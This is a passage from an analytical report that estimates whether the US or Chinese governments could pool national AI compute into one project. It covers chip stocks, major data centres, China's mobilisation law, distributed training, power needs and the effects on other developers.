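China had nearly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Huawei's output alone would increase that stock about 1.4-fold in a year. Other Chinese designers, smuggling and any legal imports would add to this. But if most of the growth had to come from domestic chips, China would be close to the slow case calculated earlier, in which the project has only about 60% of the country's compute after a year.

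The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC's scarce output was divided, giving Huawei priority. If the report is right, this is the closest known Chinese equivalent to an American priority order. However, the priority goes to a chip designer that sells to many developers, not to a particular developer.

Less is known about how Huawei divides its chips among its Chinese customers. It has put off selling them abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026). DeepSeek's order is one of the largest known. The company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026).

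DeepSeek's order is equal to half of the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A 950DT has about half the processing speed of an H100, so the order comes to roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 9% of the total computing power of Huawei's output for the year. DeepSeek wants the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them.

### East Data, West Computing

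Chinese internet users live mostly in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the government launched East Data, West Computing, a programme that moves data storage and processing inland. It designates eight hubs, four of them in the inland regions of Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Distant hubs suit work that can tolerate a short delay, such as storing backups or training models, while payments and video calls work better when they are processed close to users.

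The programme mainly determines the location of data centres, which still have separate owners. China Daily, another state newspaper, lists projects by China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei Cloud and the national weather service at Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot. In 2023, early in the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 60 data centres for AI and 633 other large data centres, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

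The National Unified Computing Power Network is meant to connect these sites, and Bloomberg's sources put the target date at 2028. It pools information about capacity and access to it, but not ownership. A typical job would go through these steps:

1. Data centres report which chips they have free, for how long and at what price.
2. A customer describes a job, including the type of chip, the memory and the software it needs.
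3. A scheduling platform finds a site with suitable spare chips.
4. The customer's data and program travel to that site over the network.
5. The site runs the job, returns the results and charges for the time.

The network can schedule only the capacity that owners release in the first step, which is much less than a single project would need. If 70% of China's 2 million H100e were busy at any time, the network could offer customers up to 600,000 H100e, in small amounts at hundreds of sites, without taking any from current users. A project like the one in AI 2027, with half of the country's chips, would need 1 million, so officials would have to take at least 400,000 H100e from people who were using them.

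They would also have to guarantee that the other 600,000 chips stay available. Which chips are spare changes as their owners' customers log on and off, but a large training run needs the same chips for months.

Some sites in the network are large enough to matter by themselves. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon began operating a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou, which Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) describes as an important node of the national supercomputing internet, a related state network. If used only to serve users, the cluster could handle 5% to 10% of China's demand for AI-generated text. The state could probably reserve a cluster like this for one project without much trouble, though the project would then have only that cluster's capacity.

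### Provinces build faster than Beijing would like

Local governments have strong reasons to build their own data centres. Graylin and colleagues report that the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth of the tax base, innovation and social stability. A new data centre helps with several of these even if the central government doesn't need it.

Inner Mongolia is the largest example of China's compute buildout. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that the region plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, more than a third of the 2 trillion in the national plan. Projects already running account for only 7.5% of the region's planned investment. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited in May 2026 to press for a computing industry that does not depend on foreign technology. Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against building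 too many low-quality data centres, and Trivium China asks whether plans on this scale are compatible with those warnings.

The same article helps show whether China's official compute totals count 8-bit or 16-bit operations. It puts Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277 exaFLOPS, about 17% of the national total. If those are 8-bit operations, that equals 140,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's estimates for just two sites in the region already added up to 164,000 by mid-May. The official figures therefore probably count 16-bit operations, which would give Inner Mongolia about 280,000 H100e and the whole country about 1.6 million. The national figure is a little below Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 2 million, as expected if officials leave out smuggled chips.

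### What the largest sites contain

The most detailed evidence of what Chinese construction has achieved comes from Huawei's data center campus in Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied the campus using satellite images and public documents. They measured the buildings' cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they checked the power estimate against the campus's substation and backup generators.

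Huawei's flagship campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older chips, together equal to 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and 4% of the compute China had at the end of 2025. The servers are of a type designed mainly for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users rather than a single project.

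The Horinger campus is smaller than another in the region, run by the data centre company VNET, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts at 123,000 H100e. ByteDance may own and use the chips there, but Epoch AI marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, while the VNET campus could reach 388,000 by late 2027.

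People familiar with the matter said that Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had built a 1-gigawatt data centre that used only Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026). The company did not respond to a request for comment. TechNode (2026) reported that only part of the site was operating.

A finished building may contain far fewer chips than its power supply could run. Horinger's 113,000 chips correspond to 170 megawatts of power for computing, so a full gigawatt would require about 660,000 similar chips, more than 80% of the chips Huawei made in 2025. Tom's Hardware likewise objects that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

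Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that Z.ai says it serves one of its models on more than 100,000 domestic chips, though the company would not confirm who made them. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, that many would use about 150 megawatts. The article does not place the chips at the gigawatt site, and Z.ai also has several smaller clusters.

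In Ulanqab, the same Inner Mongolian city as the VNET campus, the wind power company Envision is building an 800-megawatt data centre for two unnamed internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. DeepSeek's planned site in the city could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

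| Site | Owner or main user | Size | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei, probably with many users | 81,000 H100e | Operating and growing |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 H100e | Operating and growing |
| Sugon cluster, Zhengzhou | Part of a state network | 100,000 chips | Operating |
| Z.ai site, location undisclosed | Z.ai | 1 gigawatt, number of chips unknown | Reported to be partly operating |
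| Envision campus, Ulanqab | Two unnamed internet companies | 800 megawatts planned | First 120 megawatts built |
| DeepSeek site, Ulanqab | DeepSeek | 1 gigawatt planned, with at least 160,000 Huawei chips | Planned, not confirmed by DeepSeek |
| JD Cloud cluster | JD Cloud and its customers | 100,000 chips | Planned |

### What mobilisation law would allow

If persuasion failed, China could use its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which goes much further than the Defense Production Act. It lets the legislature's standing committee order a full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. In an emergency, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take the necessary measures before the committee acts, reporting to it as they do so. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence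 Law made threats to the country's "development interests" another ground for mobilisation, a phrase broad enough to cover a technology blockade.

Mobilisation would give the state several of the powers described earlier, all at once. Companies that supply energy, materials and equipment for military production must serve it before other customers, as under a priority order. If public reserves are not enough, the state can requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises. The law exempts a few things, such as homes and daily necessities, but not data centres. Owners must hand over what officials requisition, and the state must return it after use and compensate them for losses. The state can also take control of information networks and energy supply.

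An American president has no comparable general power to requisition data centres. However, foreign governments would probably read a formal mobilisation under the Chinese law as preparation for war, so it is a poor way to start an AI project quietly in peacetime. Beijing might not need the law anyway, because the Party appoints the heads of the state carriers and few private companies would go to court over an informal request from the central government.

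Neither the law nor an informal request would give the state control of chips abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners in other countries. If officials moved all of this training to a project inside China, the project would have many chips but would lose access to the best ones unless the foreign owners kept renting them out.

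### The record compared with AI 2027

In AI 2027, China's leaders have nationalised AI research by mid-2026. The best researchers work for a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company. The new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

Some of the scenario's background was correct. China is short of chips and looks for ways around the shortage. The government has a stake in a leading developer and has become more protective of Chinese models. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

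As far as anyone outside China can tell, Beijing has not begun managing the nation's chips as one pool, which is the scenario's central event. The scenario's project has almost half of China's compute, but the largest operating site in the table has about 6%. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still buy or rent their own chips, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are each planning or building their own data centres. Alibaba and the state carrier China Telecom have been the biggest builders so far, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. In July, Moonshot, another leading developer, stopped taking new subscribers because it did not have enough compute for its existing ones. Beijing could have eased that shortage if it controlled a national pool of chips.

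Nobody has published reliable figures for how much compute each of these companies uses. The number of Chinese developers is shrinking, since the Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. This could concentrate compute over time, but Graylin and colleagues attribute the decline to competition and give no indication that the state ordered it.

### Does Beijing want one AGI project?

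Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a top priority of the Chinese leadership. The government's 2017 AI plan already included research on general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with backing from the science ministry, and in 2023 it adopted measures that mention AGI and provide for pooling compute from several clouds. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party leader, called on the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Johnson sees these steps as part of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

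There is good reason to doubt that AGI is as central as he claims. Much of his evidence concerns large general-purpose models, which a government might want for factories and hospitals even if it did not believe in AGI. The new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, but on AGI it says only that China should "explore" its development. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, finds few official signals on AGI, though she thinks it is significant that there are any. Chinese developers told Graylin that they see AGI, which they define as a system capable of doing human work, as one of several long-term goals.

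Even if Johnson is right about the goal, his evidence points to many companies and provinces competing for it with state support, rather than to a single project. Beijing has its institute, Shanghai has its own AGI programme, and Inner Mongolia and Anhui have held AGI competitions with prizes or subsidies for companies that settle there. Such a system might produce AGI, but it spreads the chips across many projects.

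A secret project is harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers sites with only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images can show that a data centre is running, but not who is using it. Officials could therefore reserve part of several ordinary-looking data centres for one developer without anyone abroad noticing. A project with half the country's chips would be much harder to hide, because ByteDance, Alibaba and the other large users would suddenly have far less compute for their own models and customers.

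## Whether chips from many owners can serve one project

National totals count a million H100e in one building the same as a million spread across a hundred sites. These totals measure nominal compute, the combined rated speed of all the chips. Usable compute is the part a project can put to work, and its size depends on the task. Some tasks need thousands of closely linked chips of one type, while others need hardly any links between chips.

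### What each kind of work needs

The most demanding task is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers normally do it synchronously, with all the chips moving in step:

1. The developer loads several copies of the model, each spread over many chips because one chip cannot hold it.
2. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change.
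3. The copies exchange these changes, called gradients, and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average and starts on the next batch.

One slow chip or poor link holds up all the others at the third step. Traffic is even heavier inside each copy, because chips that split each layer's arithmetic have to combine their results at every layer. Usually only chips in the same server or rack have links fast enough for that.

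| Work | Links it needs | Where a seized fleet could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training one large model | Very fast within a site, dedicated fibre between sites | A few of the largest sites |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Fast where the model is updated, ordinary where it makes its attempts | One large site, with most others making attempts |
| Generating synthetic data (text a model writes for later training) | Ordinary | Almost any site |
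| Research experiments | Fast within each experiment | Many medium-sized sites, one experiment each |
| Serving users | Fast within a server or rack | Almost any site |

A seized fleet could do all five at once, but it could support only one or two very large pre-training runs. For example, Dean estimates that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 from at least three cloud companies. He thinks its largest run could use only about 100,000 of them because the data centres were not well enough connected.

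This limit matters less if pre-training is a small part of the work. Dean's best guess is that pre-training took 24% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and would take 16% of a leading developer's compute in 2026. The true share may be lower, because Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### Different chips and separate software

A seized fleet would contain several generations of chips. If a synchronous run gives each chip the same amount of work, a chip twice as fast as the others sits idle half the time. Giving faster chips more work avoids this. *ETH* (2026) tested a system that does so on models of up to 175 billion parameters. The tests combined three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B and, separately, Nvidia's A100 with its RTX 3090, a gaming card.

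Chips from different makers are harder to combine because each maker has its own programming tools and software for sending data between chips. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected the two companies' chips directly and reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, but their models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

In the larger test, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Tang, Li and colleagues (*H2*, 2025) trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips of four designs. The mixed cluster was up to 16% faster than expected from uniform clusters of the same chips. A likely reason is that chips with a lot of memory complemented others that were quick at arithmetic.

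Tang and colleagues also found that the same program gives slightly different results on different types of chip, because the chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. They trained a smaller model for 300 steps on each type and compared its errors with those on an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within the 1.5% they had set as acceptable. However, a frontier run can take more than a million steps, so 300 steps are weak evidence that the differences would stay small over a run that long.

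In the United States the main divide is between Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs. Hu and colleagues did not test the two together, but a project could give each type separate jobs instead of mixing them in one run. Anthropic already uses Amazon's Trainium chips in Indiana and Nvidia's in Memphis, which shows that one developer can adapt its models to several types of chip and divide the work among them. A project built around OpenAI's software would have to adapt its models to Google's TPUs before it could use those chips, which make up about a quarter of the world's compute.

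### Training across distant sites

Several companies have already trained models across more than one building. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The analyst Dylan Patel says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of fibre deals to link its data centres.

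Epoch AI also worked out what a much larger run would need, using a model with 72 trillion parameters. In its plan, a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects 23 sites in the eastern United States that have 10 gigawatts of power in total. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, so the sites must exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the training time.

- The signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre.
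- The gradients come to 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 million billion bits. A link that carries 6 million billion bits a second sends them in about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the plan is feasible in theory. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Getting permits for the fibre in many states would be a larger difficulty. A project that seized existing sites also could not choose locations to suit the network, as Epoch AI could.

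Google has developed a training method that needs much less network capacity. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. From time to time it sends part of its copy to a central computer. Once a minimum number of learners have done this, the computer combines what they have sent, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and returns the result. If one site slows down or fails, the others keep training.

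This matters for a merged fleet because very large runs break down constantly. If each chip fails about once a year, as the Google team assumed, a run with 2.4 million chips suffers a failure every 13 seconds. The team simulated how much of the fleet's time would go into useful work:

| Number of learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary synchronous training) | 88% | 69% | 40% |
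| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The team used only about a thousand physical chips. In the largest field test described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 billion bits a second. The model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. Sites with different generations of chips can each work at their own pace, so the method would suit a seized fleet well. But nobody has publicly shown that it works for a model as large as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from 2025, which has 2 trillion parameters, more than 150 times as many as the model in the field test.

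### Servers, staff and customers

A project could avoid long links by moving the servers to one place. An Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips provides about 180 H100e and draws 132 kilowatts. Moving 100,000 H100e would therefore require a building with cooling and about 73 megawatts of power for 550 racks. Companies rarely leave such buildings empty, so most seized servers would do more work if they stayed where they were.

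A site's staff would have to stay too. At one failure per chip per year, a site with 300,000 chips has more than 800 failures a day, and its own technicians know its cooling, network and software best. American priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the government would probably leave each operator in charge of its site and tell it whose work to run.

Customers are the harder problem, because cloud companies store their data at the same sites and would need time to copy it elsewhere before clearing the machines. A government could stop the services anyway, but many of its own agencies rent from the same companies.

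### How much electricity 27 million H100e need

Berg and Ho estimated that their pool of 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts. This is probably far too low. They assume that an eight-chip H100 server needs 10,200 watts, that cooling and other overheads add 10%, and that new chips become 40% more efficient each year. They also list a utilisation of 40%. If every chip were only as efficient as an H100, the pool would need:

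27 million × (10,200 ÷ 8) watts × 1.1 = 37.9 gigawatts

To get from there to 7.4 gigawatts, the chips would have to average 5.1 times the H100's efficiency, which is nearly five years of progress at 40% a year. If Berg and Ho also multiplied the power by the 40% utilisation, the chips would need to be only about twice as efficient, or two years of progress. That fits a pool of chips bought up to 2027 much better, so they almost certainly did multiply by the utilisation.

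Utilisation, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that a run achieves, belongs in the calculation of training speed but not of power, because a chip, its memory and the network still use electricity while the chip waits for data. For Google's TPU servers, Epoch AI takes peak power to be 1.3 times the average, so the average is 77% of the peak. An older Epoch AI study found that ordinary data centres draw only about 40% to 60% of their capacity. According to the American think tank IFP, however, AI data centres try to run near full capacity around the clock because their chips cost so much more than electricity.

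Without the utilisation factor, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts. Other sources suggest a similar figure or a higher one:

| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the 40% factor | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| Dean's figures for chips made in 2026 and 2027 | 550–700 | 15–19 GW |
| Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site in late 2026, without cooling | 820–860 | 22–23 GW |
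| Nvidia GB200 racks, with cooling | 1,080 | 29 GW |

The last two rows describe hardware from 2025 and 2026, and chips bought in 2027 should use less power. The corrected 18.5 gigawatts is therefore a reasonable estimate for a pool that includes many newer chips, but too low for one assembled today.

The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that chips would run short before power did. They pointed out that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That is more than the original 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of the corrected 18.5. Epoch AI forecasts that even in 2030 the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

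No single site is close to this size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as having 1,037 megawatts for computing. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and Abilene has 824. The project would need about 16 sites the size of New Carlisle. The five largest sites that companies plan to complete by 2028 would together have 9.1 gigawatts, a little over half of what the project needs.

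This is mainly an argument against putting the whole project in one place. Chips that are already running have power, so a government that took them over could keep running them where they are without building new power stations. New chips would need more electricity, but they would need the same amount if the companies owned them.

### What takes years

If a project needs more sites than already exist, spending more money can shorten the wait only partly. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which worked out how long companies typically wait between planning an investment and using it. The figure for grid connections comes from Epoch AI's study of training across distant sites, and the figure for transmission lines comes from IFP.

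| What the project needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | 6 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| A large power plant | 2–3 years |
| New equipment for an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |
| A grid connection of more than 200 megawatts | More than 4½ years |
| A new transmission line | 10 years |

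Builders can move faster than this. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built Colossus 1 in 122 days and doubled its chips in another 92. Larger sites take longer. Those Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. Packaging lines expand faster than chip factories, and TSMC reportedly increased its packaging capacity 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. But more packaging does not help if memory is the scarcest part.

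Companies often avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. This has worked at the scale of hundreds of megawatts, but when Epoch AI wrote its study, no planned AI site had more than a gigawatt of its own generation. Gas turbines are also scarce, and IFP says the largest manufacturer, GE Vernova, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A priority order could move a project up the queue for turbines, as it could for chips.

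Grid operators build enough power stations for the few hours when demand is highest, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they cut their use for 22 hours a year. A government could make those cuts a condition of connecting data centres to the grid, which may be much faster than building more power stations.

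Test runs take time too. The run Berg and Ho propose is about 500 times as large as Grok 3's. A cautious developer might first try runs 10 and 100 times as large as Grok 3's. The full pool could in theory supply the compute for the first in two days and for the second in 20. In practice both would take longer, because adding chips does little to speed up a smaller model's training once its batches are large enough. Staff would also need time after each run to find and fix problems.

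### A project's first six months

Suppose the US government had started a project on 1 January 2026, when about 11.5 million H100e were running in the United States. The table below gives estimates of how much of this compute the project could have used by the end of June.

| Step | Assumption | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal compute | 72% of the world's 16 million | 11.5 million |
| Keep existing services running | They need half the chips | 5.8 million |
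| Take over the rest | At a steady rate over three months, so 75% are available on average | 4.3 million |
| Allow for failures and gaps between jobs | 10% of chip time lost | 3.9 million |

Over the six months, the project could have used about a third of the nominal compute. The largest reduction, a rough estimate of half, is for existing services, in line with the shares that OpenAI, Google and Meta use for customers and advertising. If the government had stopped all these services, the project would have had 7.8 million H100e on average. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the starting stock falls to 8.6 million and the final figure to 2.9 million.

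One pre-training run could have used much less. According to Epoch AI, four of the largest sites with Nvidia chips at the start of 2026 were Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (370,000 H100e), Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 (280,000 each), and Abilene (250,000). Together they had 1.18 million H100e, or 1.1 million after failures. Using even that much in one run would require the project to link four sites in three states within three months. The buildings at each site would also have to be connected to one another, and Epoch AI says they are not always.

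If the four sites then trained one model for the remaining 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would complete about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 16 times the compute used to train Grok 3, but less than a tenth of what the same calculation gives for all 11.5 million H100e.

The project would therefore have gained much less for its largest run than the consolidation factor suggests. The country had 6.6 times as many chips as OpenAI in total, a gain worth 16 months. But OpenAI already used Abilene and shared Fairwater with Microsoft, and linking those two sites would have given it up to 620,000 H100e for its own run. The project's four sites had only about twice that, a gain worth roughly six months. The other chips would mainly have helped with experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

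New chips would have helped the project quickly. If the American stock was growing threefold a year and the project received 80% of the chips that started running between January and June, it would have had almost 3 million more H100e on average over those six months. Many of the new chips would have been in large new buildings, which suit pre-training better than the sites that house most of the older stock. Epoch AI projected in June that Colossus 2, Abilene and Meta's Prometheus site would each have at least 1 million H100e by November.

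In China, the same assumptions would reduce a stock of 2 million H100e to about 680,000. A single run would be harder to assemble, because the chips come from several makers and the sites are smaller. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, one of China's largest at the start of 2026, had about 130,000 H100e. To train a model on several times that number, a Chinese project would probably have to link distant sites, combine chips from different makers, or both. Such a project therefore has more to gain than an American one from methods like those of Tang and colleagues.

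## What happens to other developers in the same country

A single project adds few chips to a country at first, so almost all the chips it gains come from other users. Some lose chips they already use, and others wait longer for new ones. No government is known to have diverted chips from its AI developers in this way, but a commercial shortage in 2025 and 2026 put many developers in a similar position. Their experience is the best available guide to how the losses would spread.

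### Tenants lose their chips first

Developers that rent computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the most exposed, because the government can redirect the machines they use without moving or seizing anything.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leading one. The leader's share of the world's compute would rise from 20% to 50%. American companies together hold 70%, so the combined share of the leader's domestic rivals would fall from 50% to 20%. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a legal and political "nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted, but think the government might win them over by bringing them into the project.

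How much each rival loses depends on whose chips the government takes. Suppose Washington had built a project around OpenAI at the end of 2025 and given it half of the 11.5 million H100e running in the United States. The project would have needed 4 million more than OpenAI already used. If every other user had given up the same fraction of its compute, each would have lost about 41%. If the government had taken all 4 million from the other four leading developers, they would have lost more than 90% of theirs.

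### Higher prices and longer queues

Other developers also get fewer new chips. Once a project has first call on deliveries, everyone else competes for the remainder, and rents go up. The commercial shortage has already raised rents. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents for newer chips have risen faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by the autumn the rent for an H200 had gone up 160% since January. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

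Small customers often cannot get chips even at these prices. Exame reports that Microsoft rents out Nvidia's Blackwell chips only in lots of at least 1,000 for a year, and gives priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spend most on its cloud. The cloud company CoreWeave now asks smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Other providers ask for up to 30% of the contract price in advance, or a guarantor. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) found that Indian start-ups wait three or four months for chips, even though they often have both investors' money and free cloud credits.

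Developers can fail to get even a small amount of computing power. In 2025, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If the GPUs were H100s, that was about a hundred-thousandth of the American stock. Y Combinator later set up a cluster for its own companies.

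Companies that fear losing access to GPUs hoard them, which makes a shortage worse. Exame cites a report by the software company Cast AI that 95% of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations sits idle because they reserve more than they need. Cast AI sells tools to reduce such waste, so the figure deserves caution. A state project would give companies a much stronger reason to hoard capacity.

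### Postponed work, departing staff and foreign chips

A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora in 2026 partly to free compute for coding and business products. Anthropic kept its services running but had frequent outages. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic's Claude service for software developers was up 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which means it was offline for about 23 hours, and some business customers left. Both companies were among the best-supplied developers in the world. A developer that had just lost 41% of its chips would probably have to postpone its largest training runs, since cutting off customers would also cut off its income.

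Researchers may move to whichever developer has the most chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. He may have had other reasons for leaving. If one project had most of the country's chips, a researcher who wanted to work on the largest models would have only one obvious place to go, so the project could attract rivals' staff without compelling anyone to join.

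Investors would have less reason to fund the companies left behind. According to Hindustan Times, the venture firm Radical Ventures already asks compute providers about capacity for a start-up before deciding whether to invest.

The remaining option is to look abroad. Staff at the broker San Francisco Compute have searched for spare chips as far away as Manila. But only about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China, and American cloud companies own some of it, so the US government could pressure those companies over their foreign chips too.

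Chinese developers have been short of compute for longer. Graylin and colleagues call the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but say engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips. In July 2026 Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers. If a national project took over the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, its rivals would be left with Huawei's chips, which practitioners in Shanghai called roughly two generations behind.

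### Four groups of users

| Group | What it would probably lose | What it could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier rivals | The large, well-connected sites a project needs for pre-training | Smaller sites, foreign data centres or a merger with the project |
| Start-ups | Small clusters and short contracts | Investors' shared clusters, open models and less reliable providers |
| Universities | Rented hours, because their grants are fixed | Older chips and public research clouds |
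| Ordinary cloud customers | Cheap AI services and spare capacity at busy times | Smaller models |

Frontier rivals have the most to lose because they compete with the project for the same sites. Start-ups and universities need far fewer chips, but they have little bargaining power. Hindustan Times reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 60% in a year, and a fixed grant buys 37.5% fewer hours at the higher price. Ordinary cloud customers, such as banks and hospitals, would probably keep their service longest, because cutting them off would soon draw complaints from voters.

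### When the others recover

Other users' compute can recover while the project keeps growing. Take the figures from AI 2027's Chinese project, which gets half the installed chips and 80% of new ones, and let the national stock grow 2.25 times a year. Count the stock on the first day as 1. Everyone else falls from 1 to 0.5 and then receives 20% of additions:

others' compute = 0.5 + 0.2 × (G − 1)

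After a year, the national stock G is 2.25 and the other developers have 0.75. They are back at 1 after about 18 months, when G reaches 3.5. Their share of the national stock keeps falling, from 50% to 33% after one year and 29% after 18 months. Without the project they would have had 3.5 by then, so they have recovered only in the sense that they can do what they did before.

The calculation starts with the other developers holding all of the country's AI compute. If the government built the project around a company that already had 15% of that stock, the remaining developers' compute would fall from 85% to 50% of the original stock and return to 85% after 15 months.

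Recovery depends heavily on growth and on the project's share of new chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland set that share at 80% because other companies had already secured many large orders, and they expected the share to pass 90% within the year.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Recovery if the project gets 80% of new chips | Recovery if it gets 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.25 times | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
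| 1.5 times | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 1.25 times | 5.6 years | 8.0 years |

The last row is a real possibility. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 forecast, projects that global compute growth will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times a year by 2031. At that rate, many of the other developers' chips would wear out before enough new ones arrived, and those developers might never recover.

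Even without an American national project, Dean expected American users outside the leading companies to fall from 23% of the world's compute to 11% by the end of 2027. Only a decline beyond that would be an effect of the project.

### How fear of seizure could reduce output

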